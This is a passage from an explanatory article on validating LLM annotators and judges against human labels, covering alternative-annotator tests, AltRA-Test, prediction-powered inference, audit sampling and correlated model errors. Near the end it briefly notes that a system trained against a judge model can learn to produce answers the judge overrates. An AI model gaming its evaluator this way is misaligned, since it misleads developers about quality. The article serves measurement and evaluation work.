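Each item counts as 1 if the person is closer, −1 if the model is closer, and 0 for a tie. The average of these values, d, is the person's advantage. The test then asks whether this advantage is reliably smaller than an allowance, ε, which reflects how much cheaper the model is:

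t = (d − ε) / (s / √n),

where s is the standard deviation of the item values and n is the number of items. A strongly negative t counts as a win for the model.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe label 100 preference pairs, and the developer sets ε at 0.15:

| Person left out | Model closer | Person closer | Ties | d | t | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 12 | 78 | 0.02 | −2.76 | 0.003 |
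| Ben | 15 | 12 | 73 | −0.03 | −3.45 | Below 0.001 |
| Chloe | 4 | 12 | 84 | 0.08 | −1.78 | 0.039 |

For Ana, s is 0.471, so t is (0.02 − 0.15) / 0.0471 = −2.76. Making three comparisons raises the probability that the model beats at least one annotator by chance, so Calderon and colleagues apply a correction that requires smaller p-values. Here the limits are 0.009 for the smallest p-value, 0.018 for the next and 0.027 for the largest. The model beats Ben and Ana but not Chloe, which is enough to pass because the rule requires it to beat at least half of the annotators.

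With ε at 0.10, the model wins only against Ben on the same labels, so it fails. The result therefore depends heavily on the choice of ε. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowdworkers. The value is highest for experts because replacing them saves the most money, so a model may fall further short of an expert than of a crowdworker and still pass. In their experiments, almost every model passed on almost every dataset when ε was above 0.3, and almost every model failed when it was below 0.05.

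Whether a model passes also depends on how good the human annotators are. A developer could make the test easier by hiring careless annotators, so Calderon and colleagues recommend always reporting how well the annotators agreed and using a small ε if agreement is low.

### The answer depends on the task

An early study shows how much the results can vary. Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, had GPT-4 repeat 27 labelling tasks from 11 social-science datasets. The datasets were not publicly available, so GPT-4 was unlikely to have memorised them. For each task, they improved the instructions using 250 examples and then tested GPT-4 on 1,000 others.

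GPT-4's median accuracy across the 27 tasks was 85%, and its lowest was 67%. But on nine of the tasks, it either missed more than half of the items that people had put in the category or was wrong about more than half of the items it put there itself. F1 scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.97. Two tasks on the same collection of political speeches had scores of 0.26 and 0.81, so a good result on one label is weak evidence of a good result on another, even when the texts are the same.

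This variation persists in models newer than GPT-4. Calderon and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and smaller models. On a task with 16 possible labels for the relationship between two words, GPT-4o matched the majority only 38% of the time but passed, because people agreed with each other on 33% of comparisons. When it compared chatbot conversations, it matched the majority 68% of the time but failed. Failing the test doesn't prove that a model is worse than people. This failure may partly reflect a lack of data, since the dataset had only about two annotators per item.

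The results also differed between questions about the same item. All the models that could read images passed on the colours of skin lesions but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. People gave summaries the top score for consistency 89% of the time, and the only model to pass on that question was Mistral 7B, which also gave the top score to nearly everything. Across all four qualities of the summaries, its scores correlated with people's at only 0.12. Calderon and colleagues suggest giving rare labels more weight in such cases.

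This test needs about 30 labels from each person, so it often doesn't work for preference datasets, where thousands of people may label only a few pairs each. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts it to such datasets. The method draws three human labels for each item, regardless of who gave them, replaces one with the model's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. It repeats this on 300 random resamples of the items. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the resamples, alpha falls by no more than 10% of the human disagreement. For example, if people have an alpha of 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so alpha may fall by 0.06, to 0.34.

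The researchers tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, using up to five ways of prompting each model. With step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, or 35%. Counting a pass with any prompting method raised this to 47%, though several attempts also give a model more chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, while none passed on persuasiveness or loneliness. For loneliness, the human labels had an alpha of 0.90, which fell to 0.61 at best when a model's label replaced one of the three.

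There is some evidence that the test identifies models that label at least as accurately as the average annotator. On an image dataset with both reference labels and annotators' labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

The method is least informative when people choose between generated outputs, which is where it would be most useful. Alpha was below 0.2 in most datasets of this kind. The allowance grows as people disagree more, and in simulations random labels began to pass once alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2.

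A model can also pass the test on the pooled annotators but fail it within some demographic groups. On a set of safety judgements about chatbot conversations, four models passed the pooled test. When the researchers repeated the test within 13 demographic groups, only Gemma 3 12B passed in every group, and the other three failed among Latinx annotators.

### Correcting the total with an audit sample

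If a developer only wants to know how often people prefer one system to another, the model doesn't have to pass this kind of test, because an audit sample can correct the total. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes how to make the correction and calculate the uncertainty.

Suppose a model compares two systems on 10,000 prompts and prefers system B on 70% of them. People then label a random 400 of these prompts without seeing the model's choices. On the 400, the model prefers B 70% of the time and people prefer it 64% of the time. The corrected estimate is the model's overall figure minus its error in the audit:

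0.70 − (0.70 − 0.64) = 0.64.

This estimate equals the people's figure because the model preferred B as often in the audit as it did overall. If it had preferred B on 72% of the audited prompts, the audit would probably have included slightly too many prompts that suit B, and the estimate would fall to 62%.

The benefit of using the model is a narrower margin of error. With B coded as 1 and A as 0, the 95% margin is

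1.96 × √(variance of the model–person difference / 400 + variance of the model's labels / 10,000).

The first term is usually the larger because the audit is so much smaller. Suppose the model and people disagree on 20% of prompts, with the model picking B and people picking A on 13%, and the reverse on 7%. The variance of the difference is 0.20 − 0.06² = 0.196, and the margin is 4.4 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points from 400 human labels alone. If they disagree on only 6% of prompts, always because the model picks B where people pick A, the variance is 0.06 − 0.06² = 0.056.

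| Method | Estimate | 95% interval | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic labels alone | 70% | 69.1% to 70.9% | None, because the estimate is biased |
| 400 human labels alone | 64% | 59.3% to 68.7% | 400 |
| Both, differing on 20% of prompts | 64% | 59.6% to 68.4% | About 450 |
| Both, differing on 6% of prompts | 64% | 61.5% to 66.5% | About 1,420 |

The automatic labels alone give the narrowest interval, but it is wrong. In both corrected versions, the model's labels favour B by six points too much, and the audit removes this bias. The 20% case is so much worse because of scattered errors in both directions, which can't be predicted from the audit for the other 9,600 prompts. In training, by contrast, scattered errors tend to average out, and a shared bias is the greater danger.

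A model that agrees with people on 80% of items saves only about 50 human labels here. At 75% agreement with the same bias, the corrected estimate is only as precise as one from about 360 human labels, so using the 400 human labels alone would be better. People often agree with each other on no more than 75% of preference pairs, so a model could agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still make the estimate less precise.

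Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic reduce this problem in *PPI++* (2023) by giving the model's labels an adjustable weight. A weight of zero ignores them, and a weight of one gives the original method. In the example, the best weight at 80% agreement is about 0.56, which makes the 400 human labels worth about 570. At 75% agreement they are worth about 490, so the model now helps a little.

When the developer needs an unbiased estimate, moderate agreement between the model and human annotators saves little, even with the best weight. If both answers are equally common and automatic labels are practically unlimited, each human label is worth about 1.6 human labels used alone at 80% agreement, 2.8 at 90%, and 5.3 at 95%. Human noise also limits the saving. Even a perfect labeller might match a single annotator only 84% of the time, and at that rate each human label is worth less than two.

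The correction changes the average but not the individual labels. In the first example, a fifth of the 10,000 labels would still differ from a person's, and correcting the average from 70% to 64% doesn't show which ones. The method is therefore well suited to comparing systems, but it doesn't make the automatic labels better training data.

### Choosing what to audit

The basic calculation assumes that the audited items are a random sample from the same population as the rest. A sensible check can easily break this assumption, as *ParallelPARC* (Sultan, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) shows. The researchers had GPT-4 judge whether pairs of paragraphs were analogies, aiming to automate the work fully if it matched people. Annotators then reviewed the pairs that GPT-4 rated most and least likely to be analogies. GPT-4 matched the annotators' majority vote on 85.1% of these pairs.

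This was an efficient way to find good examples for the dataset, and Sultan and colleagues claim reliability only for confident cases. But the 85.1% is weak evidence of GPT-4's accuracy on the pairs in between, which a random sample would have included. GPT-4 was unsure about those pairs and probably less accurate on them.

Auditors can still check some groups more heavily, as in the example of unsafe answers, where they reviewed every flagged answer but only one in 49 of the others. They only need to know each group's sampling rate and scale up its results accordingly.

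*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the model's labels must also be independent of the audit. If a developer improves the prompt by looking at the audited items, the model will make fewer errors on them than on other items, and the correction will be too small. This problem is common in staged pipelines because they train models on the same human labels they would like to use as a check.

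The simplest solution is to set some labels aside to check the model, but this leaves fewer for training. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) instead divide the labels into parts. For each part, they train a model on all the other parts and measure its errors on that one. This uses every label for both training and checking, but never for both with the same model. They found this consistently more precise than setting aside a fraction of the labels for training alone.

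### Why another model is a weak check

Having a second model do the audit would be cheaper. This works only if the two models tend to make different mistakes, and there is good evidence that many pairs of models don't.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) tested 37 language models on more than 12,000 multiple-choice questions. All 37 got the same 160 questions wrong. If they had picked among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of the models would have chosen the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100%, depending on the question. The answer key may be wrong on some of these questions, since 37 models that agree could be right, but the models could also agree because they learned the same misconceptions.

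*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture. It was also higher for more accurate models, so improving the models does not make them more independent. Some of this agreement may come from the questions, because some wrong answers are closer to correct than others and any capable model would be more likely to choose them.

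When two models both mislabel a preference pair, they always pick the same answer, so the useful figure is how often they are wrong together. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, they are both wrong on 4% of pairs and disagree on 32%. A developer who sends the disagreements to people, and assumes that people resolve them correctly, ends up with 4% of the labels wrong. If the models are both wrong on 12% of pairs, they disagree on only 16%, so the developer pays for half as many human labels but ends up with three times as many errors. The models' agreement also rises from 68% to 84%, which the developer could easily mistake for a sign of quality.

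People share errors too. If annotators and the model all prefer a confident wrong answer, the model will pass the alternative annotator test, and prediction-powered inference will estimate how often people choose that answer, not how often it is right. Finding these errors requires an outside reference, such as running the code or asking a better-informed expert.

### When to repeat the audit

An audit measures a model's errors on particular outputs, and the model can make different errors on other outputs. Abeliuk and colleagues validated their judges only on answers from GPT-4o mini, but also used them on answers from two Qwen models. They acknowledge that they have not established how reliable the judges are on the Qwen answers.

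Suppose the developer in the earlier example releases a new version of system B that writes longer answers. The judge model picks longer answers more often than people do, and it now picks B on 74% of prompts. Subtracting the old six-point error gives 68%, which looks like a four-point improvement on the previous version's 64%. But a new audit shows that people prefer the new B only 62% of the time. The judge's error has doubled to 12 points, and the update has probably made the system worse.

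This is especially likely if the developer trained the new version to score well with the same judge, because training can teach the model to give answers that the judge overrates. The error can also change when the developer replaces the judge, rewrites its instructions or moves a trained verifier to a new kind of data, or when users start asking different questions. Continuous checks like TikTok's can catch gradual changes.

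A small follow-up audit may not reveal whether the old correction still holds. With 400 items in each audit and disagreement of about 20%, the margin of error on the difference between the two corrections is about six points, so a change in the correction from six points to ten could go unnoticed. It is safer to calculate a new correction from the new audit and to use the old one only for the system it was measured on.
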